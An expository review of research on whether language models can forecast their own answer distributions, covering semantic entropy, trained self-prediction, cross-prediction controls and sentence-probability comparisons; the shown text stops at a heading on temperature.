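# Whether language models can predict their own output distribution without sampling

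## What it means for a model to predict its own answers

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It builds a response to a prompt, such as a question, piece by piece, usually choosing each piece by a random draw. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question. A current model asked a hundred times for the capital of France will answer Paris every time, but it may give a dozen different years for the death of an obscure medieval bishop.

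Researchers often take this spread as a measure of the model's uncertainty. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used it to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In one of their examples, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the right molecular target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. The method works, but it requires generating extra answers. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) report that this takes five to ten times as much computation as a single response.

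A model that could predict the spread of its answers from one query would make most of the repeated sampling unnecessary. Such a prediction is a self-prediction, a statement the model makes from one query about a property of its own outputs. A researcher may ask for a single feature of the answer ("Would the number you give be odd or even?") or for a frequency ("How many times in 100 would you say Paris?"). The model may also write out a verbalized distribution, which is a list of answers with probabilities in one response. Other experiments instead train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the network's internal activations.

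In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) state the idea formally. They write π for the model's policy, the rule that assigns probabilities to the next token given the text *s* so far, and *f* for any property of that rule. A model is "f-introspective" if it can directly compute *f*(π, *s*) with high accuracy. To keep the computation direct, they forbid written reasoning before the forecast, since a model that may write freely could produce the answer first and then describe it.

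### From a prompt to a distribution of answers

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, often three or four characters long. In a forward pass, the network runs once over the text so far and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling procedure then draws one token using those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the network runs again. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes this loop and its main control, temperature, which reshapes the probabilities before the draw. Raising the temperature flattens them, so unlikely tokens come up more often, while lowering it favours the most likely token, which is always chosen at a temperature of zero.

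The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *s* the response, *s_i* its *i*-th token, and *s_{<i}* the tokens before that one. The output distribution is the full set of these probabilities over all the texts the model could produce for a given prompt at given sampling settings. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, sampled at temperature 1, keeping at most the 50 most likely tokens at each step and dropping any outside the top 90% of the probability. The same model at temperature 0.1 would have a much narrower output distribution, so a forecast has no definite target unless it specifies the settings.

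For most purposes the output distribution is too fine-grained. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are three texts but one answer. The answer distribution groups texts with the same meaning, and the probability of an answer *a* is the sum over all the texts that express it:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{s \in a} P(s \mid x)$$

Suppose a weak model gives probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.2 to "It's Paris", 0.1 to a full sentence naming Paris, 0.15 to "Lyon" and 0.05 to "It's Lyon". Its output distribution covers these five texts, while its answer distribution groups them by city, with Paris at 0.8 and Lyon at 0.2.

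Farquhar and colleagues put two responses in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, and they use another language model to judge this. The rule can separate answers that most readers would not see as disagreeing. For a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it separated answers that gave the year from answers that gave the exact date. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) include the choice of grouping in their version of the sum as a "collapsing function" that maps each text to a class. A different function gives a different distribution for the same model.

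### Measuring the spread

Computing the sum over texts is usually infeasible, so researchers estimate the answer distribution by sampling. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its measurements with a model that, when asked to name an animal, outputs "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If 20 samples from such a model happen to split 12, 6 and 2, the estimated answer frequencies are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Consistency is the share of the most common answer, here 0.6.

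Entropy condenses all the shares into one number:

$$H = -\sum_a P(a \mid x)\,\log_2 P(a \mid x)$$

In the example, the three terms are 0.6 × 0.74, 0.3 × 1.74 and 0.1 × 3.32, and they sum to about 1.3 bits (about 0.9 nats with natural logarithms, which many papers use). Entropy is zero when every sample gives the same answer. For three answers, it peaks at about 1.58 bits, when all three are equally common. The entropy of the answer distribution after grouping by meaning, as calculated here, is called semantic entropy. The entropy of the ungrouped texts would be higher, because it also counts variation in phrasing.

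Consistency and entropy both measure dispersion, but two distributions with the same consistency can have different entropies. A model that splits 0.6 to 0.4 between two answers has an entropy of 0.97 bits. A model with one answer at 0.6 and four others at 0.1 each has the same consistency but an entropy of 1.77 bits. A forecast can also be right about a feature of the answer without specifying much of the distribution. In the animal example, a model may correctly predict a 70% chance that the second letter of its answer is "a", but this doesn't distinguish "cat" from "bat".

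Twenty samples give a rough estimate. The standard error of a share *p* from *n* independent samples is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which is about 0.11 when *p* is 0.6 and *n* is 20. The model's true frequency for "cat" could easily be 0.45 or 0.75. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 2,400 samples.

Estimating from samples also introduces two biases, both of which make a model look more consistent than it is. First, entropy computed from sample shares is too low on average, by roughly (*r* − 1)/2*n* nats for *r* possible answers and *n* samples, a standard result restated in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026). With three answers and 20 samples the shortfall is only 0.05 nats, or 0.07 bits, but it grows when a model has many rare answers that a small sample misses. Experiments in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*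 (2025) show the same underestimation for semantic entropy at the sample sizes researchers typically use. Second, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* that the largest share in a sample overstates the largest true probability on average, because an answer often comes out on top partly by chance. Choosing the answer on one batch of samples and measuring its share on a fresh batch removes this second bias, although the chosen answer may not be the model's most probable answer.

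If the reference value is noisy, even a perfect forecaster will appear to make mistakes. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) therefore estimates a noise ceiling, the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach given the noise in the measured rates, and compares each result with it.

### One-token answers and longer ones

If a model's whole response is one token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, its next-token probabilities are the output distribution, and one forward pass computes them exactly without sampling. For example, in *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, to flip a coin that should land heads with probability 0.005. They read the probability of "Heads" directly from the model's next-token distribution, and it was 0.678.

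A researcher with access to the network's output probabilities can read how likely the model is to say Heads, but this doesn't mean the model can report it. The question "How likely would you be to say Heads?" is a different prompt and triggers a different forward pass, whose next-token probabilities are for the answer to that question. To forecast correctly, the network would have to work out internally what it would have said to the original prompt, then derive the requested number or property from the result. Binder and colleagues call this self-simulation and propose it as a possible mechanism, with earlier layers computing the answer and later layers computing something about it.

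Longer answers pose a harder problem. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, reaching about 10^47 for ten tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, which is why Kossen and colleagues describe exact semantic entropy as intractable. A forward pass over the prompt gives probabilities for only the first token, which may be "The" and so compatible with every answer. The weights and the sampling rule determine the answer distribution, but the network never computes it as an explicit list.

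Reasoning adds another layer. Many models now write out intermediate steps, a chain of thought, before they commit to an answer. If *r* stands for such a reasoning text, the probability of a final answer is an average over all of them:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose half of a model's reasoning texts lead to answer A and half to answer B. At the end of any one text, the last forward pass may put nearly all the probability on a single letter, even though the answer distribution is evenly split. The information needed to predict that split may not exist before the reasoning starts. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that on hard mathematical problems, a model can seldom predict its answer before the reasoning is complete. To obtain a reference for such cases, Naphade and colleagues average the choices from ten separate reasoning runs. They then compare that average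 with the model's forecast of its eventual choice and with the choice it makes when it answers immediately.

Models may still be able to forecast longer answers, because a network can carry a compact summary of where a response is heading without computing a probability for each possible text. There is some evidence that models do this. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) studied open-ended prompts that allow many topics. They found that models largely settle the topic of a reply before the first output token if they have gone through post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, but not otherwise. They also found that internal activations track the entropy of the next token, but this differs from the dispersion of answers. Once a model has drawn "Lyon" as its first word, it may be almost certain of every word that follows, even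 if a second run starts with "Paris" and is just as certain from there.

Some forecasts cover more than a single prompt. Answering "How often do you drop a correct answer when a user objects?" requires estimating a rate across many conversations. Blandfort and Pawar propose that the forward pass that produces a response represents the properties of that response, but that no single pass represents a rate across contexts, which exists only in how the weights behave over many prompts. If they are right, self-simulation could help with the animal question but would be of little use for the question about objections.

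### Frequency, correctness and popularity

A probability attached to an answer can mean at least three things: how often the model gives that answer, how likely it is to be right, or how common it is among people. Only the first is a self-prediction in the sense used here. The other two are estimates about the world, and a model can make them well or badly regardless of its own output distribution.

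An answer's frequency and its correctness are easy to confuse because they are often correlated. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.790, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But their method cannot detect an error that the model makes every time, such as one learned from faulty training data. Wang and colleagues likewise note that consistency measures agreement, and that a model can give the same wrong answer on every sample. Conversely, when Nakkiran and colleagues let raw pretrained models reason through grade-school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right, yet its share of the samples was well below 100%. For such an answer, a stated confidence of 95% could be a very good estimate of the chance that it is correct but a poor estimate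 of how often the model would give it.

A model's estimate of public opinion can be badly wrong as a prediction of its own answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play survey respondents with assigned demographic traits. They repeated 100 pairings of a persona with a survey question 50 times each. In 57% of the pairings, the model gave the same answer every time, so its own distribution was often concentrated on one answer. They also asked the model, in one call and without personas, how the public's responses would divide. They scored the results by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The model's estimate was closer to the real survey results (0.22) than the personas'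 pooled answers were (0.46).

The wording of the prompt determines which of these three things a model should report, and many prompts are ambiguous. For example, "Give five answers with their probabilities" could mean any of the three. An experiment tests self-prediction only if it scores the reply against the model's own samples.

### Privileged access or a learned correlate

Suppose a model forecasts that it will answer the question about the bishop inconsistently, and 20 samples confirm the forecast. The model could have made this forecast through privileged access or a learned correlate. Privileged access means that the model has information about itself that an outsider with the same inputs and records lacks. For example, the question might weakly activate several competing dates inside the network, and the forecast might depend on that competition. A learned correlate is a feature,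 such as how hard a question looks, that tracks dispersion across questions without depending on the model's own distribution. In this case, the model could have guessed, as an outsider could, that the death dates of obscure bishops are hard to remember.

A forecaster can score well by relying on a learned correlate of consistency, such as how obscure a question is. On a test set that mixes famous capitals with obscure dates, judging obscurity alone will rank the questions fairly well for almost any model. This fails where models differ. If one model saw an obscure bishop's biography many times in training and another never did, only the first will answer questions about him consistently, and the forecaster can't tell which model that is from the wording of the question.

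This is why most definitions of access involve a comparison. For Binder and colleagues, a model learns a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) similarly says that a model with access to its own state should outperform another model that sees the same external information. Researchers use four main controls to make this comparison.

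In cross-prediction, a second model with the same information predicts the first model's outputs. Binder and colleagues make this a stricter test by training the second model on records of the first model's behaviour. If the second model predicts equally well, the first model's self-prediction gives no evidence that it has access to information about itself that the second model lacks.

An input-only predictor is a simple classifier that tries to predict the same property from the prompt text alone. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) applied such classifiers to experiments in which models had to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own internal activations. The classifiers matched the models' performance even though they saw only the input embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent each token before the network processes them in context.

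A third control is to ask the same question about AI models in general. The researcher replaces "you" with a phrase such as "capable AI agents in general" and keeps all the other information in the prompt, as Blandfort and Pawar did. If the new answers predict the model's behaviour just as well, the original answers were probably based on a general picture of AI systems.

The last control is to change the model's behaviour, usually by training it further on new answers but not on questions about itself, and then check whether its predictions change too. If the predictions draw on the model's current state rather than on old facts about it, they should match the new behaviour instead of the old.

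A null result on any of these controls is weaker evidence against access when little of the model's behaviour is specific to it. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of measurable variation in behaviour that is specific to one model, which ranges from about 0.04 on a test of knowledge, where models largely agree on which subjects are hard, to about 0.97 on some tests of rule-following by AI agents. On the knowledge test, an outsider can forecast nearly everything that an insider could, so even a model with perfect access would show almost no advantage. A positive result can also mislead, because the second model in a cross-prediction test may forecast poorly for unrelated reasons, and an input-only classifier may be too simple to pick up an obvious cue in the text. It is disputed whether a forecast that passed all four controls would establish access.

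## Models trained to predict their own responses

Most later tests of self-prediction follow or dispute a design that Binder and colleagues published in October 2024. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which are now old models. They mainly asked whether a model can predict one feature of the answer it would give, and whether it does so better than another model can. This is a narrower question than whether a model can state the distribution of its answers. They also compared the probabilities the model assigned to its predictions with the frequencies of its actual responses.

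### Hypothetical questions

Each test uses two prompts. One is an ordinary request, such as naming the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji. The other quotes this request and asks what the second character of the model's response to it would be. If the model answers the ordinary request with "Togo", the correct prediction is "o". The prompts appear in separate conversations, so the model can't look up its own answer. The researchers compare the prediction with the model's answer to the ordinary request at temperature 0.

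Binder and colleagues asked for a property of the answer rather than the answer itself, because a model could reproduce the answer by responding to the quoted request and ignoring the text around it. Other properties included the first or third word, whether a number would be even, whether a multiple-choice answer would be one of two named options, and whether a choice would be the more "wealth-seeking" one. The models had to reply without written reasoning.

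The requests came from twelve datasets, six for training and six held out for testing. For example, a model might train on sequences of countries and dilemmas about wealth, and then be tested on sequences of animals and dilemmas about short-term reward.

The baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. If a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always guessing "even" scores 80%. The paper plots this baseline without giving its value, but describes the models' accuracy before extra training as comparable to it. That accuracy was 32.6% for GPT-4o, 26.4% for Llama and 16.3% for GPT-3.5.

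The researchers then trained each model further ("fine-tuned" it) on about 30,000 examples, each pairing a hypothetical question with the correct property of the model's own answer. Accuracy on the held-out tasks rose to 49.4% for GPT-4o, 48.5% for Llama and 37.3% for GPT-3.5. Some of this gain probably came from learning to attempt the task at all. Models without the extra training ("untrained" from here on) refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and a refusal counted as an error.

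### Self-prediction against cross-prediction

To find out whether the trained models were using information about themselves, Binder and colleagues trained other models on the same examples. GPT-4o, for instance, learned from records of Llama's behaviour and then had to forecast Llama's answers on unseen tasks. The table gives the accuracy for each pair, in per cent, averaged over tasks and properties. (Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-4's accuracy in predicting itself is two or three points lower.)

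| Model whose answers are forecast | Forecast by itself | By GPT-4o | By GPT-4 | By Llama 70B | By GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | – | 42 | 37 | 32 |
| Llama 70B | 49 | 32 | not tested | – | 30 |
| GPT-4 | 52 | 38 | – | not tested | 28 |
| GPT-3.5 | 38 | 37 | not tested | 34 | – |

Llama predicted its own responses much better than GPT-4o predicted them, although GPT-4o is the more capable model. GPT-4o also predicted its own responses better than Llama predicted them, so a difference in general ability can't explain the advantage models have in predicting themselves. For GPT-3.5, that advantage was less than one percentage point.

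More data did not close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, with no further gain up to 30,000. The wording of the prompts might also have contributed to the gap, because they addressed the second model as "you" while the correct answers described a different model. But when the researchers replaced "you" with "another model" in the training prompts, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting GPT-4 rose only from 34.9% to 35.7%, compared with GPT-4's 48.6% accuracy in predicting itself.

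A larger comparison in the paper's appendix complicates this result. It tests every model's predictions against every other model's behaviour. All nine models trained on another model's answers predicted their own behaviour better than that model's. When GPT-4o was trained on Llama's answers, its predictions matched its own behaviour 42% of the time and Llama's 32%. When Llama was trained on GPT-4o's answers, its predictions matched its own behaviour 45% of the time and GPT-4o's 37%. The training seems to have taught these models a procedure, such as "work out an answer and report its second character", more than facts about the other model. If so, their low scores at predicting the other model understate what an outsider could learn from the same answers.

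Fine-tuning a model to predict its own responses slightly changes its behaviour, so its answers after training differ from those in its training examples. GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 50% of the time and the old behaviour it was trained on 40% of the time. For Llama, the two figures were equal. Guo, Ruis and colleagues studied this effect directly in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained models to explain the predictions of similar models, and the explanations often described the trained model's own current behaviour better than that of the models they were trained to explain. This occurred only when the target explanations stayed close enough to the trained model's behaviour throughout training.

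### Do the probabilities match the frequencies?

The training examples recorded only the answer at temperature 0, not how often a model would give other answers. Binder and colleagues could therefore test whether a model's forecasts reflected its answer frequencies even though it had not been trained on those frequencies.

They took 1,000 held-out prompts and sampled 20 responses at temperature 1 to each ordinary request and each hypothetical question. In the animal example above, a perfect forecaster would reply "a" to the hypothetical question 70% of the time. They sorted the property values into bins by their frequency in the ordinary answers, then compared each bin's average frequency in the ordinary answers with its average frequency in the forecasts. The calibration error is the mean absolute difference between these averages, in percentage points, and zero is perfect. GPT-4o and Llama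 served as each other's cross-predictors.

| Model and property | Self-prediction | Cross-prediction | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first word | 6.2 | 22.7 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o, second character | 12.5 | 20.9 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4o, ethical stance | 6.9 | 42.4 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4o, among options | 11.9 | 18.0 | 26.4 |
| Llama 70B, first word | 3.1 | 24.0 | 23.4 |
| Llama 70B, second character | 8.7 | 21.3 | 23.0 |
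| Llama 70B, ethical stance | 25.3 | 19.5 | 24.8 |
| Llama 70B, among options | 12.9 | 17.0 | 14.0 |

Self-prediction training gave GPT-4o the lowest error on all four properties. For Llama, it helped a lot with first words and second characters and barely with multiple-choice options. It did not help with ethical stance, where the cross-predictor did better. The score averages within bins, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, and a model with a low score may still be far off on individual prompts.

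The paper also splits the error for second characters by rank. For GPT-4o, it was 22.1 points on the most common character, 4.5 on the second most common and 3.8 on the third. For Llama, the errors were 12.3, 3.5 and 3.4. Binder and colleagues take the small errors on the lower ranks as a sign that the models account for alternatives, and suggest that a model may simulate its whole distribution of possible behaviours rather than only the most likely one. But the second most common value can't have a share above 50%, nor the third a share above 33%, which leaves less room for error on these ranks. The share of the most common value is the closest this experiment comes to measuring consistency, and GPT-4o predicted it poorly.

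None of these models stated a probability. The forecast distribution came from asking the hypothetical question 20 times, so the method as used here saves no sampling. A researcher could often read the forecast from the output probabilities of one forward pass instead, since the reply may be a single character.

In the online discussion after the paper's release, a reader objected to its reliance on repeated sampling, comparing the model to a black box that returns random integers. Anyone can find the distribution of the integers' last digits by running the box many times and recording each last digit, but describing that distribution without repeated runs requires knowing something about how the box works. The reader suggested asking a model for its three most likely answers and their probabilities. One of the paper's authors replied that training a model to write out such a distribution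 should work. Another author thought it was a good experiment but doubted that it would add much to the paper's evidence. It is, however, a more direct test of whether a model can state how much its own answers vary.

### Changing the model's behaviour

Binder and colleagues tested whether the forecasts relied on old facts about the model. They took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 ordinary answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions among the examples. This training also changed GPT-4o's answers to requests outside the examples, and the researchers tested its forecasts on those requests.

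The forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The difference was largest for ethical stance, at 76.0% against 24.0%, though this property has only two values, so random guessing would have scored 50%. Fine-tuning can make a model's answers less varied and so easier to predict. After the researchers adjusted the test set to remove this effect, the averages were similar, at 36.3% and 21.3%.

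GPT-4's predictions also matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour (33.6% vs. 12.2%). Llama's did too on average (30.4% vs. 19.5%), but when it was asked whether its answer would be one of two named options, its predictions matched the old behaviour 69.6% of the time. Fine-tuning on more than the 1,000 examples made models lose their ability to predict themselves.

Stored facts about past behaviour can't fully explain the forecasts, at least for GPT-4o and GPT-4. The forecasts must depend on something that the second round of training changed when it changed the models' answers.

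### Longer answers and unfamiliar tasks

Accuracy fell quickly after the first word of the response. After training, GPT-4o correctly predicted the first word of its answer 61.6% of the time, the second word 15.1% and the third 8.6%. Llama's figures were 67.3%, 12.2% and 6.1%. Binder and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of simulating several tokens within a single forward pass.

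Earlier experiments tested properties that depend on most or all of a response, such as the name of the main character in a story, the number of words in a text, the sentiment of a film review and whether an answer would be correct. Most models did no better than the majority-answer baseline. Training GPT-4o to predict whether it would be swayed by a user asking "Are you sure?" brought no significant improvement, and its accuracy stayed close to 50%.

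The skill also transferred poorly to other tests of self-knowledge. As a control, the researchers trained a second copy of GPT-4o on similar tasks that it could learn from examples in the prompt, without self-knowledge. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, the self-predicting model scored 0.48 and the control 0.49. The exception was a subtest on predicting the model's own tokens, which is very close to the task the self-predicting model had trained on. It scored 0.41 there, and the control scored 0.26.

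These limits matter for forecasting semantic entropy, which depends on the meaning of whole answers rather than on their first words.

### Two deflationary readings

Binder and colleagues suspect that the trained models rely on self-simulation. Given a prompt that ends "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally compute the next word, "Fuji", and then extract its second letter, "u". Singh and colleagues accept that this would be privileged access, since an outsider can't recover the simulated answer from the prompt, but they point out that self-simulation doesn't require the model to represent its own processing.

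Critics in the online discussion proposed an even simpler explanation, that fine-tuning had taught the models to ignore the hypothetical wording. A model would then treat "What would be the third letter of your response?" as "What is the third letter of the next country?" Answering this takes two steps of reasoning, as does naming the mother of the 42nd US president without writing down "Bill Clinton", but it doesn't require the model to consider itself. The model would predict its own answers better than another model could merely because it tends to give the same answer when a question is rephrased. One critic argued that linear regressions fitted to two random halves of a dataset may likewise resemble each other more than either resembles a logistic regression, without this being evidence that linear regression is introspective.

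The researchers replied that untrained models do badly on hypothetical questions, which would be odd if the questions were mere rephrasings. The critics answered that training may have taught the models to ignore the wording. The researchers then agreed that the words "if you were asked" may not matter, but thought it important that the model had to compute a further property of an answer specific to that model. Two capable models can both work out who the president's mother was because the facts are in their training data, but a model trained on another's answers still can't work out which country the other would name.

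They also argued that a model could learn something about itself even with this minimal strategy. People can learn about their own values by imagining what they would do in the trolley problem, a thought experiment about sacrificing one person to save several. Similarly, a model could learn whether it tends to seek wealth by working out how it would answer a question about charging customers more. A question about the capital of France would be a poor test because nearly every model gives the same answer.

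Another critic asked why accuracy was so low if a model needed only to run the query internally. The authors responded that models are much more accurate when asked to reproduce their answer than when asked for a property of it. GPT-3.5 could reproduce its answers fairly well but struggled to identify properties of them. They added that the answers of OpenAI's models sometimes vary even at temperature 0, which limits how accurate any prediction can be.

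These replies make a good case that the forecasts contain information specific to the model, but they don't show that the model represents the question as being about itself. Whether a model simulated itself or ignored the wording, we would expect it to forecast its own answers better than other models could, its forecasts to follow changes in its behaviour, and its forecast frequencies to roughly match its answer frequencies. If anything, ignoring the wording better explains the cross-trained models, which kept forecasting their own answers after training on thousands of examples of another model's answers.

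One critic proposed longer responses as a better test, arguing that a model that knows it dislikes violent films should be able to predict that its review of a slasher film would be negative without writing the review. The researchers agreed about longer responses, but noted that an outsider with enough records of the model's responses could learn the same tendency. The failed film-review experiment was already close to this test.

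### Untrained models and later comparisons

Binder and colleagues found little sign of self-knowledge in models that had not been trained to predict their own responses. GPT-3.5's forecasts matched its own answers 16% of the time and GPT-4's answers 20% of the time. GPT-4o's forecasts matched its own answers 31% of the time and Llama's answers 30% of the time. Only Llama's forecasts matched its own answers clearly more often than other models' answers (30% against 24% or less), and that 30% did not beat the baseline of always guessing the most common answer.

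*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Laine and colleagues found several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were somewhat good at predicting their outputs in hypothetical situations, but barely above chance at predicting which of two equally applicable rules they would follow. The paper attributes the self-prediction results to a model's access to its own learned abstractions and does not take them as evidence that a model is aware of its own processing.

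In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a separate model made the forecasts after reading an explanation of the target model's answer. For every model family tested, the target model's own explanations improved the forecasts more than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. This advantage may come partly from reasoning that the target model had already written out, so it doesn't establish that a model can make such a forecast before answering.

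Two further comparisons found no general advantage for self-prediction. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Song and colleagues (2025) found that a model's judgments about sentences tracked its own probabilities no better than other models' judgments did. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) tested Llama and Qwen models on questions about their own and each other's behaviour. The stronger Qwen model could outperform Llama even on questions about Llama. Self-prediction did have an advantage on one task with a different pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

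Training also produces large gains on subtler properties than the second character of a word. In an experiment that Singh and colleagues describe, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose between products such as condos and refrigerators, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation between reported and actual weights. Even for preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models, it rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

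But self-prediction can also improve because training makes a model's behaviour easier for anyone to predict. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict themselves, the models' self-reports improved on DiscrimEval, a test of discrimination in decisions about people. A forecast that averaged the behaviour of a pool of models, without consulting the model in question, improved too, because the training had made each model's behaviour more typical of the pool.

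## Asking models about sentence probabilities and sampling temperature

Binder and colleagues found their clearest signs of self-prediction in models they had trained for it. Other researchers have asked models without such training about properties of their output distributions. In one study, researchers asked models which of two sentences was better or more likely, then compared the replies with the probabilities the same models assign to those sentences. Two other papers examined models' reports of their sampling temperature, the setting that narrows or widens the distribution.

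### Judging pairs of sentences

With an open model, a researcher can compute the probability of any sentence exactly, without sampling. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) did this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* for 21 open models from four families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

Their first experiment used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is". For each pair they computed two scores. The direct score is the difference between the log probabilities of the two sentences:

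$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The prompted score comes from a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", which the model must answer with "1" or "2". The score is the difference between the log probabilities of those two answers, averaged over both orders of the sentences so that a bias toward answering "1" cancels out.

Suppose a model assigns the sentence with "are" eight times the probability of the one with "is". The direct score is ln 8, or about 2.1. If the model picks the "are" sentence with probability 0.9 when it comes first and 0.8 when it comes second, the prompted score is the average of the two log odds, ln 9 and ln 4, or about 1.8. If the model's replies are based on its own probabilities, the two scores should correlate across sentence pairs.

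The researchers took 1,048 pairs from a standard grammar test and from articles in a linguistics journal. Their main analysis kept the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, because a pair that every model gets right shows nothing specific to any one model.

The second experiment tested word prediction instead of grammar. The model received the beginning of a sentence and two possible last words of similar frequency, for example "marriage" and "fielder" after a clause about Van Gogh proposing. The items came in four sets of 1,000, built from Wikipedia, recent news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words. The nonsense and random items have no right answer, so two models can't agree on them merely because both are right.

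The models did well on the grammar pairs both when prompted and when the researchers compared sentence probabilities. Prompting gave better results than comparing probabilities for models with at least 70 billion parameters, and worse results for smaller ones. But the two methods often picked different sentences. Their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was only about 0.25, and on the 294 pairs the correlation between a model's prompted scores and the scores based on its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25.

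### Controlling for similarity between models

Even a weak correlation could be a sign of access if a model's replies matched its own probabilities better than they matched another model's. But a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so we would expect some advantage even without access. Song and colleagues think this may explain part of Binder and colleagues' result, since that experiment didn't control for how similar the models were.

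The researchers define the similarity of models A and B as the correlation between their direct scores, which come from the models' probabilities. They then fit a regression that uses this similarity and the type of pair to predict how well A's prompted scores, which come from its replies, match B's direct scores. B may be A itself, the same model trained from a different random seed, a version of A with or without instruction training, another model in the family, or an unrelated model. If models had access to their own probabilities, A's prompted scores should match its own direct scores better than similarity alone predicts.

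Models showed no advantage when paired with themselves rather than with similar models. In the grammar experiment, the fitted match is about 0.13 both for a model paired with itself and for a model paired with a seed variant that has a similarity of, say, 0.9. After adjustment for similarity, the match was about 0.05 higher for other family members and unrelated models than for the model itself. This may only mean that a straight line fits badly at the top of the scale, where a model's similarity to itself is exactly 1. The word-prediction sets showed the same pattern, and an analysis of only the largest models also found no advantage for self-pairs.

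The closest comparison is between versions of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models that differ only in random seed. The average correlation between one version's replies and another's probabilities ranged from 0.14 to 0.40 across datasets. Using the same version for both changed the average correlation by −0.011 to +0.008, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

### How far the null result reaches

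The OLMo comparison is the best controlled, but it uses models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and no instruction training, which are among the least suited to answering questions about themselves. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might behave differently. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes their finding as being about some smaller models, although the models tested included Llama 3.1 405B.

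Most of the prompts asked about English, which is a bigger limitation for studying self-prediction. Only three of the eight grammar prompts asked what the model itself would produce, as in "Which sentence are you more likely to produce?", and only two of the six word-prediction prompts did. The main results average over all the prompts. A model that answers "Which sentence is grammatically correct?" from its knowledge of grammar has followed the prompt, whether or not its answer matches its own probabilities.

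In some cases, a model's prompted judgments and its sentence probabilities should differ. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 newer models on sentences whose meaning depends on stress. In reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is fine and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. When asked to choose, Google's Gemma 4 31B picked the right sentence in up to 95.3% of pairs, far more often than a comparison of its sentence probabilities did. Pasternak attributes this to models rarely emphasizing words unprompted, which makes both sentences unlikely outputs and the comparison between them noisy. Consistent with this, replacing capitals and boldface with random symbols reduced the accuracy of the probability comparison more than that of the prompted choice.

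Pasternak suggests that prompts test something like comprehension, while probabilities test something like production. If this distinction holds, a model may judge a sentence correctly and still predict poorly whether it would write that sentence. Pasternak also points out that the conclusion of Song and colleagues rests on null results.

These tests were easier than forecasting dispersion in one respect, because the sentences were already in the prompt and the network computes a probability for each next token as it processes them. Those probabilities depend on the question that comes first, so they aren't exactly the ones the researchers measured, but they carry related information. To forecast dispersion, a model would need to summarize the probabilities of texts that aren't in its prompt. Also, even if one sentence is eight times as probable as another, the two together could hold nearly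 all of the probability or a trillionth of it, so their ratio is weak evidence about dispersion.

### What temperature does to the probabilities

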